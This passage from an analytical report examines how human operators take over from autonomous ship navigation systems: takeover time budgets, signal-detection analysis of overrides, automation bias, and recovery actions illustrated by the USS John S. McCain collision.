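1. They drew an event sequence, a diagram of how the situation can unfold. It begins with another boat on a collision course. The ferry deals with a single boat, but if there are two, the operator must notice them, take control and steer clear. Each step can succeed or fail, and the sequence ends in safety, a near miss or a collision.
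2. In a task analysis, they divided the operator's part into small tasks, such as spotting the danger, pressing the button, assessing the risk and moving the joystick. They turned each task into a possible error, such as pressing the button too late, and chose a way to measure most of these errors in the simulator or through interviews.
3. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect under each combination of causes. They drew an arrow wherever the experiment showed a statistically significant effect. They filled in the tables by counting, so three timely takeovers in four sessions became a probability of 0.75.

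The network can then estimate how often an operator with three ferries in heavy traffic will take over too late. The results table gives late shares of 0.25 and 1 for the 20-second window, with and without a warning, and 0 for both 60-second conditions. Giving the four conditions equal weight,

P(late | complex task) = (0.25 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.31

For the simple task, the same calculation gives (0 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.06.

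The network also works backwards, from a failure to its likely causes. If complex and simple tasks are equally common, the probability that a late takeover happened during a complex task is

P(complex task | late) = 0.3125/(0.3125 + 0.0625) = 0.83

An investigator could use this to decide where to look first. But Cheng and colleagues' example assumes that both the takeover and the manoeuvre after it failed. That could not happen in their experiment, because if the boat hit the ferry before the takeover, there was no later manoeuvre to fail.

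The figure of 0.31 also depends on the weights, which come from the design of the experiment and not from a real canal. Suppose that only 5% of real hazards leave as little as 20 seconds, and that the warning works 90% of the time. For the complex task, the probability becomes

0.05 × (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.016

This is about a twentieth of the original figure, though the operators and experimental results are the same. Both figures are probabilities per hazard, so to estimate how often the ferry will crash, an analyst would also need to know how often two boats approach it in this way.

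### Problems with the figures

The experiment had very few people in each condition, with 32 participants and 32 possible combinations of its five two-setting factors. If the groups were equal, each percentage for the 20-second window comes from four people. When all four fail, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 40% to 100%. At 60 seconds, none of the 16 people failed, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 21%.

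Small groups also make the p-values harder to interpret. If the groups were equal in size, the table implies five late takeovers without a warning and one with it, and the same split between the complex and simple tasks. But the published p-values for warnings and complexity differ, so the analysis probably compared takeover times in seconds, not the number of late takeovers. Comparing times could exaggerate the effect of the available time, because people with 60 seconds can act more slowly and still be in time. A simple test of the late and timely counts gives p-values of about 0.02 for the available time and 0.17 each for warnings and complexity. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that 20 seconds is too short than that warnings and complexity have separate effects.

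The number of collisions does not match the table either. With four people per condition, the table implies 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 late takeovers (an overall failure rate of 19%), but Cheng and colleagues report ten collisions before takeover (31%). The paper's tables of what happened after takeover fit the 22 sessions that would remain after ten collisions, and they appear to include only 14 of the 16 sessions with 60 seconds available. Two operators may therefore have failed to take over within 60 seconds, which would contradict the finding that everyone did. Missing data or unequal groups could also explain the discrepancy. Veitch (2023) has placed the experiment's raw data in a public archive, so other researchers can check.

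The probability of 0.20 for an adequate takeover at 20 seconds may be too low. It is the product of 0.625 and 0.3125. The first is the average share of timely takeovers in the table. The second is 5/16, which appears to be the share of all 16 short-window sessions in which both boats were far enough away. If so, and if that share already excludes late takeovers, multiplying by 0.625 removes them twice. The correct probability would then be 0.31, still less than half of the 0.69 for the longer window.

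The experiment also cannot show that experience makes no difference. Even if the two groups of 16 had identical averages, the true difference between navigators and gamers could be about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction. Cheng and colleagues left experience out of the network because its effect was not significant, so the network assigns both groups the same error probability. The two groups may also have had different advantages that cancelled out, since navigators know how boats behave and gamers are used to screens and controllers. Veitch and colleagues concluded that both groups had useful skills and neither did better overall. The result is for moving a small ferry by joystick and may not hold for a large ship in a strong wind.

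Participants were probably more alert than operators at work would be. They knew they were in an experiment, and each had already dealt with a handover when the second event came, so they had good reason to expect trouble, though they had to detect that event themselves. In the gyrocompass experiment described earlier, by contrast, more than half of the navigators never reacted to the fault. Cheng and colleagues also assumed that every participant watched the screens and noticed any warning, because the researchers had made sure of both. Their error probabilities therefore exclude operators who are looking elsewhere or miss the alarm.

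These times apply to a small, slow ferry in a canal. A larger ship takes longer to turn or stop, so its operator may need to take over minutes before a collision. But a ship in open water can often detect a hazard much earlier. Cheng and colleagues accept that other vessels and waterways need their own time limits.

### Inland vessels and merchant ships

An experiment on highly automated inland vessels suggests a similar lower limit. Shyshova and colleagues (2024) found that takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, according to Christensen and colleagues. Together with the ferry experiment, this is a good reason not to design a system that gives operators only 20 seconds, but it does not show that 30 or 40 seconds would be enough.

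People who are away from the controls need much longer. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 licensed captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. It treated the ship as an autonomous system from the captain's point of view, because the ship runs without the captain until someone asks for help. The captain then has to get to the bridge, find out what is wrong and take command.

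The captains estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Their estimates had almost no correlation with experience. The researchers also asked about two particular calls:

| Call | Average time to respond | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
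| Most stressful | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The captains responded about equally fast in both cases, although they had less time in the stressful one. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains hurry to the bridge before knowing how urgent the problem is and judge that on arrival. An officer who calls late therefore cannot count on the captain to respond faster.

On average, the captains had about five minutes to spare in their most stressful cases, but averages can hide failures. Some estimates for an emergency were as high as ten minutes. Suppose that response times have a median of three minutes and available times a median of eight. If both follow lognormal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, and are independent of each other, the probability that the captain is too late is

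P = Φ(−ln(8/3)/√(0.6² + 0.6²)) ≈ 12%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About one call in eight would fail even though the typical captain had plenty of time. If both spreads shrank to 0.4 with the same medians, the probability would fall to about 4%. Cutting the median response from three minutes to two, with the original spreads, would lower it to about 5%. Preventing unusually slow responses and late calls can therefore help as much as making the typical captain faster.

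The survey's clear weaknesses are that it relied on memory, had a small and self-selected sample, and included the walk to the bridge, which an operator already seated in an ROC would not need. But the captains also had another person to explain what was happening, which a remote operator may not have. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge alarms and messages as effective. An operator who has to rely on automated messages may save the time spent walking but take longer to understand the situation.

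The estimates differ largely because they start the clock with people in different places:

| Source | Person taking over | Type of evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Operator already watching a small ferry | Simulator experiment | 20 seconds often too short, 60 seconds usually enough |
| Shyshova and colleagues | Operator of an automated inland vessel | Experiment | More than 20 seconds |
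| Rødseth and Wennersberg | ROC operator who receives an alert | Expert judgement | Less than 1 minute |
| Wróbel and colleagues | Captain called to the bridge | Survey | About 3 minutes in an emergency |
| Rødseth and colleagues | Crew member who is asleep | Rough planning value | 20 minutes |

Before choosing one of these figures, a designer has to decide where the operator will be and what else they will be doing. An operator supervising several ships may be busy with one when another needs help, so the time budget has to include that delay. As of late 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one person could supervise several vessels well enough in realistic conditions.

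A system can also gain time by making the vessel safer while the operator gets ready. Christensen and colleagues propose cautious manoeuvres for this purpose, but choosing one takes time. They found that vision-language models that answered in under ten seconds understood scenes almost as well as slower ones. Ten seconds is acceptable if the operator needs three minutes, but it is half of a 20-second window. The manoeuvre also has to suit the traffic. In the Norwegian scenario, the ferry stopped to avoid one boat, which put it in the path of another.

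## How operators judge whether the system's decision is wrong

The software sometimes chooses a poor manoeuvre even when every part of the ship is working as designed. The operator sees the new route on the chart and may have only a minute to decide whether to let the ship follow it.

An operator who sees only the route has to work out from it how the software interpreted the traffic. If a ship is crossing from starboard and the new route turns to starboard, the operator can infer that the software has detected that ship, classed its own vessel as the one that must give way, and planned to pass astern. With three ships nearby, the same route could result from several interpretations. The operator also couldn't tell from the route whether the software had detected a kayak and left room for it or had missed the kayak and would clear it by luck.

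### Two opposite mistakes

An operator who misjudges the system's decision can let a bad manoeuvre continue, which can end in a collision, or override a good one. Overriding a good manoeuvre usually delays the ship by a few minutes, but it can also put the ship on a worse course than the one the software had planned.

Signal detection theory separates two causes of these mistakes. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell bad proposals from good ones. The threshold is how bad a proposal has to look before the operator overrides it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight of AI in general.

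Let H be the share of bad proposals that the operator overrides and F the share of good ones. If Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the operator is guessing. A positive c means the operator is reluctant to override, and a negative c means the operator is quick to do so.

An operator who overrides 90% of bad proposals and 10% of good ones has good judgement, with a d′ of 2.56 and a c of zero. If 2% of the software's proposals are bad, then out of 1,000 proposals the operator overrides 18 of the 20 bad ones and 98 of the 980 good ones. Only 18 of the 116 overrides, or about 16%, are justified. If half of the proposals were bad, 90% of the same operator's overrides would be justified.

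The operator could avoid most of the needless overrides by raising the threshold, but would then miss more bad manoeuvres. In the table, d′ stays at 2.56 and only the threshold changes.

| Good proposals overridden | Bad proposals overridden, out of 20 | Good proposals overridden, out of 980 | Share of overrides justified | Best threshold if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.6 | 294 | 6% | 340 times a needless override |
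| 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 49 times |
| 1% | 11.9 | 9.8 | 55% | 3.4 times |

The last column comes from comparing the harm done by the two mistakes. A threshold is best when a missed bad manoeuvre does ((1 − p)/p) × exp(−d′c) times as much harm as a needless override, where p is the share of proposals that are bad. A collision can easily do more than 49 times as much harm as a short detour, so an operator whose overrides are mostly needless may still have the threshold about right.

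Operators struggle to learn from experience how often their overrides are needed, because a manoeuvre they reject never takes place. An operator who counts every override as a rescue would conclude that the software is wrong in 116 cases out of 1,000, almost six times the true rate, and would trust it too little. If the company then replays the cases and shows that 98 of the overrides were needless, the operator may become embarrassed about intervening and override less often, without getting any better at recognising a bad manoeuvre. The bottom row of the table shows the result of this shift, with eight of the 20 bad manoeuvres going ahead instead of two. A manager who treats each needless override as a mistake also discourages the operator from intervening.

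### Fifty-six decisions in a Norwegian fjord

A simulator study published in 2024 measured both kinds of mistake. Seven navigators each faced the same eight traffic situations in random order, making 56 runs. The researchers took the situations from real traffic around a ferry crossing in Storfjorden, in north-western Norway. In each run, the autonomous navigation system of an 80-metre container ship called the navigator to the bridge and showed a proposed route on an electronic chart. The system would start the manoeuvre one to two minutes later. The navigator had to intervene if, and only if, necessary.

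Three experts independently judged when an intervention was needed, and the method excludes any situation on which they disagree. The researchers then counted how often the navigators intervened in time when they needed to, and how often they left a good manoeuvre alone.

Misses were as common as needless overrides, and correct interventions were as common as correct decisions to leave the system alone. Half of the runs therefore needed an intervention, and the navigators as a group had no bias toward or against intervening (c = 0). Individual navigators differed greatly, however. One intervened in seven of the eight situations, catching all four bad proposals but overriding three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice and so must have missed at least two bad proposals.

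The situations also varied in difficulty. All seven navigators overrode one of the bad proposals, but in another situation five of them overrode a proposal that the experts considered good. The traffic there was harder to read because a ferry was giving way to a cruise ship when the rules required the ferry to hold its course. Two of these five needless interventions brought the ship close to another vessel, so intervening is not always the cautious choice. In interviews afterwards, the navigators responsible were unaware of how close they had come and thought they had handled the situation well.

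Several of the navigators who intervened needlessly had no objection to the proposed manoeuvre but wanted to carry it out sooner. Using override counts to measure distrust would misjudge these navigators. A button that let them approve the manoeuvre immediately might have prevented some of their overrides.

Navigators who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023), which appears to cover the same experiment, describes a situation in which two ships approached from starboard. Participants thought the route passed ahead of both ships, but it passed astern of the first. Researchers have since tried showing more of the system's reasoning, as in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), which a later section discusses.

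Seven participants are too few to estimate how often navigators in general would make each mistake. A bigger limitation is that half of the proposals were bad, which gave the navigators good reason to be suspicious. An operator who sees one bad proposal in 50 would probably set a higher threshold for judging a proposal wrong, and so miss more of the bad ones. The study is more useful for showing which situations confuse navigators and how far their thresholds can differ.

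### Advice from a commercial system

The Norwegian researchers used a mock-up with routes that an experienced navigator had drawn in advance. Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, tested Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a product from the Finnish company Wärtsilä. AIM suggests changes of course or speed to avoid other ships, assuming those ships will keep their course and speed. The officer can accept or ignore the advice.

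Nineteen Swedish navigators took part, from final-year students to pilots and instructors. In each exercise, three of them commanded three ships that were about to meet. They had ten minutes to write down their plans and what they expected the others to do, then sailed for about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without.

In 40 of 55 cases (73%), the navigator's plan broadly matched AIM's first suggestion, although more than half of those 40 differed in timing or in the size of the turn. The researchers compared the plans with what the ships did to see whether AIM had changed the navigators' behaviour. They judged that it had probably influenced the navigator in 11 of the 29 runs with AIM, possibly in two and not at all in 16. Navigators completely abandoned their plan in only seven of 58 runs across all the exercises, so in some of the 11 runs they probably adjusted their plan towards AIM's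 suggestion without replacing it.

The report is unclear about whether navigators could see AIM's advice while planning. It describes the instructor switching AIM on after the plans were complete, but also lists AIM among the sources available for planning. If some navigators had seen the advice, the 73% overstates how often they and AIM reached the same answer independently.

Weber and colleagues did not score AIM's suggestions as right or wrong, and one suggestion shows why doing so can be difficult. AIM advised a ship to turn to port when another was approaching head-on 12 nautical miles away, while the advice on the other ship's bridge was to turn to starboard. The collision regulations require both ships in a head-on meeting to turn to starboard. But the first ship had land to starboard and a slower ship to overtake, and whether the rule applies at that distance is debatable. Only one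 participant had considered turning to port. A navigator who rejected the advice could have been correcting an error or passing up a sensible early manoeuvre.

Scoring a navigator with signal detection theory requires first settling whether the system's decision was right or wrong. This was possible in the Norwegian study because its experts had to agree. At sea, operators also face cases on which experts would disagree, and the regulations require "good seamanship", which has no exact definition.

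### Automation bias and disuse

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's advice more weight than it deserves, often instead of looking for other evidence. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues distinguished two resulting errors. A person makes an error of omission when they fail to act because the automation has not prompted them to, and an error of commission when they follow its advice despite contradictory information. An operator makes an error of commission if they let a bad manoeuvre continue because the chart shows a neat route around the traffic.

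AI errors can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. This evidence comes from medicine, where a doctor can study a still image, while a navigator has to judge a changing scene.

Advice can change how much evidence people need to reach a decision without changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026) showed this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, in which 290 members of the public judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Sensitivity and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was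 present. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling right from wrong answers, but their evidence thresholds shifted just as much.

This experiment measured the threshold for accepting a theme, not for overriding a manoeuvre. The maritime equivalent might be an officer who needs less evidence than usual to believe another ship is giving way, because the software's route assumes it. Benk and Miller conclude that exploring evidence without a recommendation does not change the threshold, but their data are less clear. The threshold also fell in the group that did this, by about half as much as with a plain recommendation, and the experiment may have been too small to distinguish such a fall from no change.

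The opposite of automation bias is disuse, in which people reject or ignore automation that would have helped them, often after seeing it make an error. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, interviewed the 19 navigators who had used AIM. When its advice conflicted with their plan early in an exercise, they generally criticised it strongly and soon disregarded it, and some called it dangerous. They tolerated later conflicts if it had agreed with them at first.

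Judging a tool by its early suggestions is partly reasonable, because one bad suggestion is stronger evidence against a tool with no record than against one that has already given 20 good ones. But a navigator who stops looking at the tool will not see the good advice that might change their mind. The navigators also took early agreement with AIM as confirmation, and one compared it to a "buddy". Yet AIM and the navigator both relied on AIS data, so an error in that data could have misled them in the same way.

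In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025), 11 operators and experts described what builds and damages their trust in uncrewed vessels. A fault in one system could make them doubt others. When one vessel's AIS stopped working, the operator stopped trusting the other information the vessel sent, although its reported position was fine. Another participant lost a good deal of trust after random thruster and communication faults that nobody could explain. Participants were sceptical that automated collision avoidance could cope with the variety of situations at sea. Good experience in different conditions built their trust, as did operating a vessel within sight, where they could understand how it was reacting to the weather.

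After one fault, an operator has good reason to doubt other systems that share a power supply or data link with the failed one. Doubting unconnected systems as well may lead the operator to discard evidence needed to judge the next manoeuvre. Five of Lynch's 11 participants had never operated such a vessel, so some of what Lynch recorded is expectation rather than experience. Lynch also cites a 2019 study which found that Royal Navy personnel underused several automated systems because they did not trust them or understand what they could do, so the problem is not confined to new vessels.

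Efforts to prevent automation bias can go too far. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to help human overseers stay aware of this bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that this one-sided focus could encourage overseers to reject good outputs, harming the organisation and the people affected by the decisions. A ship operator who has learned only to distrust the software might behave like the Norwegian navigator who intervened seven times out of eight.

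### What operators say and what they do

*Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) defines trust in a MASS as the belief that it can understand its situation and carry out its tasks properly. Relying on the ship is a behaviour that also depends on other things, such as how busy the operator is and who will be blamed for a collision. An operator can report little trust and still leave the software in charge. In the gyrocompass experiment described earlier, some navigators who missed the fault said they did not trust autonomous systems.

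In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) measured stated trust through an online survey that ran from December 2025 to mid-April 2026. It drew 66 complete responses, about half from captains and officers of the watch. Participants looked at still images of developing encounters and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with an AI assistant's recommendation and the importance it gave to speed and rudder.

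On average, participants disagreed that the assistant was unreliable or deceptive, but were neutral on whether they could trust it. Their trust was almost the same in a simple encounter and in dense traffic, and did not differ significantly with age or experience at sea. Few said the assistant had changed what they intended to do. In written comments, participants worried about faulty sensor data and that junior officers might stop thinking for themselves.

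Most participants had given the expected answer before they saw the assistant, which was never wrong, so they had little reason to change their minds. The survey therefore does not show that mariners are hard to influence. It also could not detect automation bias, because someone who followed the assistant blindly would have been right every time. It does show how mariners feel about such an assistant when it works, which may affect whether they use one at all.

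Madsen and colleagues gave their seven participants eight suggestions from the system. Four were worse than the available alternatives, though none would have caused a collision. Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100%, the participants' average ratings were 58% for the system's trustworthiness and 44% for their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions. Two participants said that no suggestion had been misleading.

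The navigator who intervened in seven situations may have rated the system about as trustworthy as the one who intervened in two. If this paper and the 2024 study number the participants in the same way, the first navigator rated its trustworthiness at 66% and the second at 70%. Neither paper confirms that the numbering matches, but it would be simple to check.

Lynch and many other researchers recommend calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. This helps an operator set a sensible threshold, but it does not show which proposals are bad. If an operator knows that the software is right 98% of the time but cannot tell its good proposals from its bad ones, the best policy is to accept every proposal or override every one, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Either policy would work as well without a person watching. Lynch cites a 2023 study of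 remotely piloted aircraft in which training in trust calibration reduced how much the automation's errors affected trust but did not help people detect failures.

### Should operators decide before they see the advice?

An operator could form a plan before the software shows its own. This keeps the operator's judgement independent, and a difference between the two plans draws attention to something missing from one of them. Benk and Miller's results give this approach some support, since their participants judged by a different standard once they had seen a recommendation.

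The objection is that people tend to defend a decision they have already made. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, none of them maritime, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When an AI's advice conflicted with people's first answer, they rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong, but also in 66% of cases where it was correct. If each rejection is counted as an override, this gives a d′ of only about 0.43. People rejected most of the wrong advice mainly because they rejected most advice that conflicted with their first answer.

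Berger and colleagues still want people to decide independently, but when the first person disagrees with the AI, they would have a second person who has not seen the AI's answer break the tie. They estimated the accuracy of this arrangement by combining decisions that people had already made alone. The arrangement was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong.

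For a ship, the second figure is worrying, because catching the software's mistakes is the main reason to have a supervisor. Overall, the arrangement was about 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences carried over to software that is right 98% of the time, the arrangement would pay off only if letting a bad manoeuvre through cost less than about 43 times as much as a needless override:

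(0.98 × 10.4)/(0.02 × 11.9) ≈ 43

The harm may well be less than that for a close pass in open water, but it is probably much greater for a ferry full of passengers. In the ferry's case, the usual arrangement, in which a stubborn operator makes the final decision, would be safer.

Time also limits how operators can check a decision. A tie-breaker has to be available and already know the traffic, and the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets would have needed one in 22% to 49% of cases. Deciding alone is slow too. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they simply received one. An officer using AIM has time to explore the evidence, because in the Swedish exercises its advice came 20 minutes or more before the ships would be closest. The Norwegian navigators had a minute or two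 and had not been following the traffic, so they would have found it much harder.

A quicker version would ask the operator only which vessel the ship most needs to avoid, then show the software's route and the vessel the software identified. In the Swedish study, the navigator and AIM identified the same vessel in 44 of 56 cases. A mismatch would therefore be uncommon enough to notice, and it would show the operator which vessels to check. None of these studies tested such a question, but a simulator experiment could, by comparing how many bad routes operators catch with and without it.

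## Bringing the vessel to a safe state

After taking control, an operator still has to get the vessel out of danger, and the first few commands can make the situation worse. A careful operator starts with a quick check and a cautious action, and leaves most of the diagnosis for later.

### The order of recovery actions

Suppose that a ferry's software is steering it towards a moored barge, and an operator in an ROC has just pressed the takeover button. The most urgent actions come first:

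1. Confirm who has control and in which mode. The operator reads the control indicator, then makes a small movement with the joystick, away from the barge, and checks that the thrusters follow.
2. Stop the situation from getting worse. Slowing down usually helps, because it gives the operator more time and makes a collision less violent.
3. Choose between a fallback state, such as holding position, and an active manoeuvre, such as steering round the barge.
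4. Tell others. Nearby vessels need to know what the ferry cannot do and which way it is moving, and the passengers need to know that someone is responding.
5. Diagnose only as far as the next action requires. To steer clear of the barge, the operator has to know whether the thrusters work, but not why the software chose that route.

Some of these steps can overlap, because a second person can make the radio calls while the first steers. The first step should still come before any large command, because an operator who is wrong about the mode can't predict what the command will do. The emergency card aboard the *Manawanui* also began with a switch to hand control.

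Swedish operators described a similar order in a think-aloud study, *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems* (Asplund and Ulfvengren, 2022). Eight operators from two government agencies talked through simulated failures of autonomous ships. In one scenario, where a ship was approaching an area with divers, the operator said they would slow the ship and contact whoever was responsible for the decision. When the interviewer asked about dropping the anchor, the operator agreed that a traffic operator should be able to do so if there was no time to call anyone. The study recorded what operators said they would do when prompted by an interviewer, so it is evidence of how they reason, not how well they would perform.

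### When stopping is dangerous

A small ferry in a sheltered canal can usually stop almost at once and stay where it is. A large ship in a channel can do neither. If a vessel slows at a constant rate a from speed v, it travels

d = v²/(2a)

before it stops. A ferry making 3 knots that slows by 0.1 metres per second each second stops in about 12 metres. A large ship making 12 knots that slows by 0.02 metres per second each second needs about 950 metres and five minutes. These rates are invented, but the difference between the two vessels is realistic.

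The large ship also becomes harder to steer as it slows, because less water flows past its rudder. Once it has stopped, wind and current carry it sideways. With a cross-current of one knot and 150 metres of deep water beside it, the ship would reach the edge of the channel in about five minutes. A ship following a nautical mile behind at 12 knots would arrive at about the same time. It may therefore be safer to keep just enough speed to steer and to ask for tugs.

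The right fallback state also changes along a voyage, so planners have to choose one for each stretch.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small ferry in a quiet canal | Stop and hold position | Another boat is heading for the same spot |
| Small ferry with smoke on deck | Go to the nearest quay | The ferry loses power on the way |
| Large ship in a narrow channel | Slow down, keep enough speed to steer, call tugs | The steering fails completely |
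| Ship in open sea | Slow down or drift | Heavy weather or a shore downwind |
| Vessel working beside an offshore platform | Move away slowly | A false position reading sends it the wrong way |

The first row describes what happened in the Norwegian simulator experiment, where the ferry stopped for one boat and ended up in the path of another. Christensen and colleagues also warn that stopping to wait for a human is sometimes impossible and can increase the danger.

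### The collision of USS *John S. McCain*

The US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died. The destroyer's steering and propulsion system was computerised but did not use AI. The crew believed they had lost steering, and several of their attempts to recover turned the ship further towards the tanker.

According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017), the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once. He ordered the watch to leave steering with the helmsman and move the throttles to the next console, the lee helm. The crew unknowingly moved steering there as well. When the helmsman turned his wheel and nothing happened, he reported a loss of steering, although the steering had never stopped working.

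*Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, reconstructed the next three minutes from electronic records. At the start of those three minutes, the tanker was less than 560 metres away on the destroyer's port side.

| Time | What the crew did | Course and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering; the crew shift steering to the aft station | 228°, about 20 knots |
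| 05:22 | The crew switch on the lights of a ship that cannot manoeuvre; the captain orders 10 knots and, 40 seconds later, 5 knots | 216°, 18.6 knots |
| 05:23:00 | The aft station has control at about this time | 194°, 15.8 knots |
| 05:23:15 | The helmsman takes steering back on the bridge | Still turning to port |
| 05:23:25 | Soon afterwards, the aft station takes steering again and the rudder goes 33° to port | 183°, 13.8 knots |
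| 05:23:40 | The crew apply starboard rudder | 177°, 11.8 knots |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker's bow hits the destroyer's port side | Heading almost steady |

The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to starboard to keep the ship on a straight course. When steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to veer to port.

The captain's order to slow down then made the turn sharper. The throttles for the two propellers normally moved together, but the transfer had separated them, and the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the port propeller. The starboard propeller stayed at the 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds and pushed the bow further to port. The order was sensible, but it required both propellers to slow. The crew could have spotted the mismatch by checking the two shaft readings. Had they known the throttles were separate, they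 could have slowed only the starboard propeller, which would have pushed the bow away from the tanker.

The third cause was the 33 degrees of port rudder applied about half a minute before the collision. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau says this was a test to confirm that the aft station had steering. The US Navy says the aft helmsman took control without first checking the rudder position set on his console. In both accounts, the ship turned harder towards the tanker as the crew were recovering control. A smaller movement to starboard would have tested the steering just as well.

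On the John S McCain, nobody first established who had control. Officers on the bridge didn't question the helmsman's report, and four sailors handled the controls at the bridge console between the captain's order and the collision. The steering was in a backup manual mode that let any station take control without the agreement of the station that had it. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* names this mode as a contributing factor because it allowed a one-sided, accidental transfer. According to the NTSB findings that PassageMaker reprints, pressing the system's red emergency override button would probably have prevented the collision, but Professional Mariner reports that the crew wrongly believed the button sent steering to the aft station.

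The crew also failed to make clear to the tanker's master that they had lost steering. They switched on two red lights, which mean that a ship cannot manoeuvre, but made no radio call and did not sound the five short blasts that warn of danger. The tanker's master had tried to call the destroyer at about 05:21 and received no answer. He saw it turning and assumed it would pass safely ahead. A radio message that the destroyer had lost steering and was turning to port would have corrected that assumption. The tanker might still have been unable to slow down or turn enough in under three minutes with other ships close on both sides. The tanker sounded no warning either, and the US Navy concluded only that timely signals from either ship might have prevented the collision.

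The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Several sailors at the controls were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system. They had to work out how to use an unfamiliar console in the dark, in one of the world's busiest straits, while other people were changing its settings.

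### When a vessel will not hold its position

To hold position as a fallback state, a dynamic positioning (DP) system has to keep its thrusters running. This can fail in two ways. In a drift-off, the thrusters push too little and the wind or current carries the vessel away. In a drive-off, the thrusters push the vessel out of position, for example because the system is using a false satellite fix.

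Suppose that a vessel is working 50 metres from a platform. If it starts from rest with a constant acceleration a, it covers a distance d in

t = √(2d/a)

If a drift-off accelerates the vessel at a hypothetical 0.005 metres per second squared, the vessel hits the platform after about 141 seconds. If a drive-off accelerates it ten times as fast, it hits after 45 seconds. If the operator can slow the vessel only as fast as the thrusters sped it up, they have to reverse the thrust before the vessel has covered half the distance, which is about 32 seconds into the drive-off.

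The remedies are also opposite, since a drift-off calls for more thrust against the wind and a drive-off calls for removing the thrust that is pushing the vessel off position. The operator therefore has to tell the two apart, and the thruster readings may be enough. If they show strong thrust in the direction the vessel is moving, it is a drive-off. The operator can then take manual control and stop the vessel before finding out which position sensor was wrong.

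Even a DP system that works correctly can hinder a rescue. *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes three drills with three mariners on *MF Estelle*, an automated ferry that crosses a canal in Stockholm. A life vest represented a person in the water. In two drills, one mariner did everything on board. In the third, one mariner worked on deck while another steered from a mock ROC.

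In one of the solo drills, the operator brought the ferry close to the vest, set the DP system to hold position, and went out on deck to pick the vest up. The system restarted the thrusters to keep the ferry in place, which pushed the vest away. The operator had forgotten to press the emergency stop while hurrying between the bridge and the rescue gate. In another incident, a mariner shut down the wrong pair of thrusters and blamed the layout of the controls. If a real person had been in the water, either mistake could have put them close to a running propeller.

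The DP system was following the operator's instruction to keep the ferry still, but the operator's goal had changed to protecting someone beside it. Shutting off the thrusters also causes problems, because the ferry then drifts and is harder to manoeuvre. The mariners said afterwards that they would rather steer by hand in an emergency. Three drills are too few to show how often such mistakes happen, but they revealed a conflict between the automation and the rescue procedure that the written instructions relied on the operator to remember.

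### A staged emergency on a ferry without a crew

*Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same research group then used *MF Estelle* to practise an emergency with no crew on board. One operator ran the ferry from a mock ROC, while three members of the Stockholm Fire Department acted as rescuers and three researchers acted as passengers. Sweden's rescue coordination centre was on standby.

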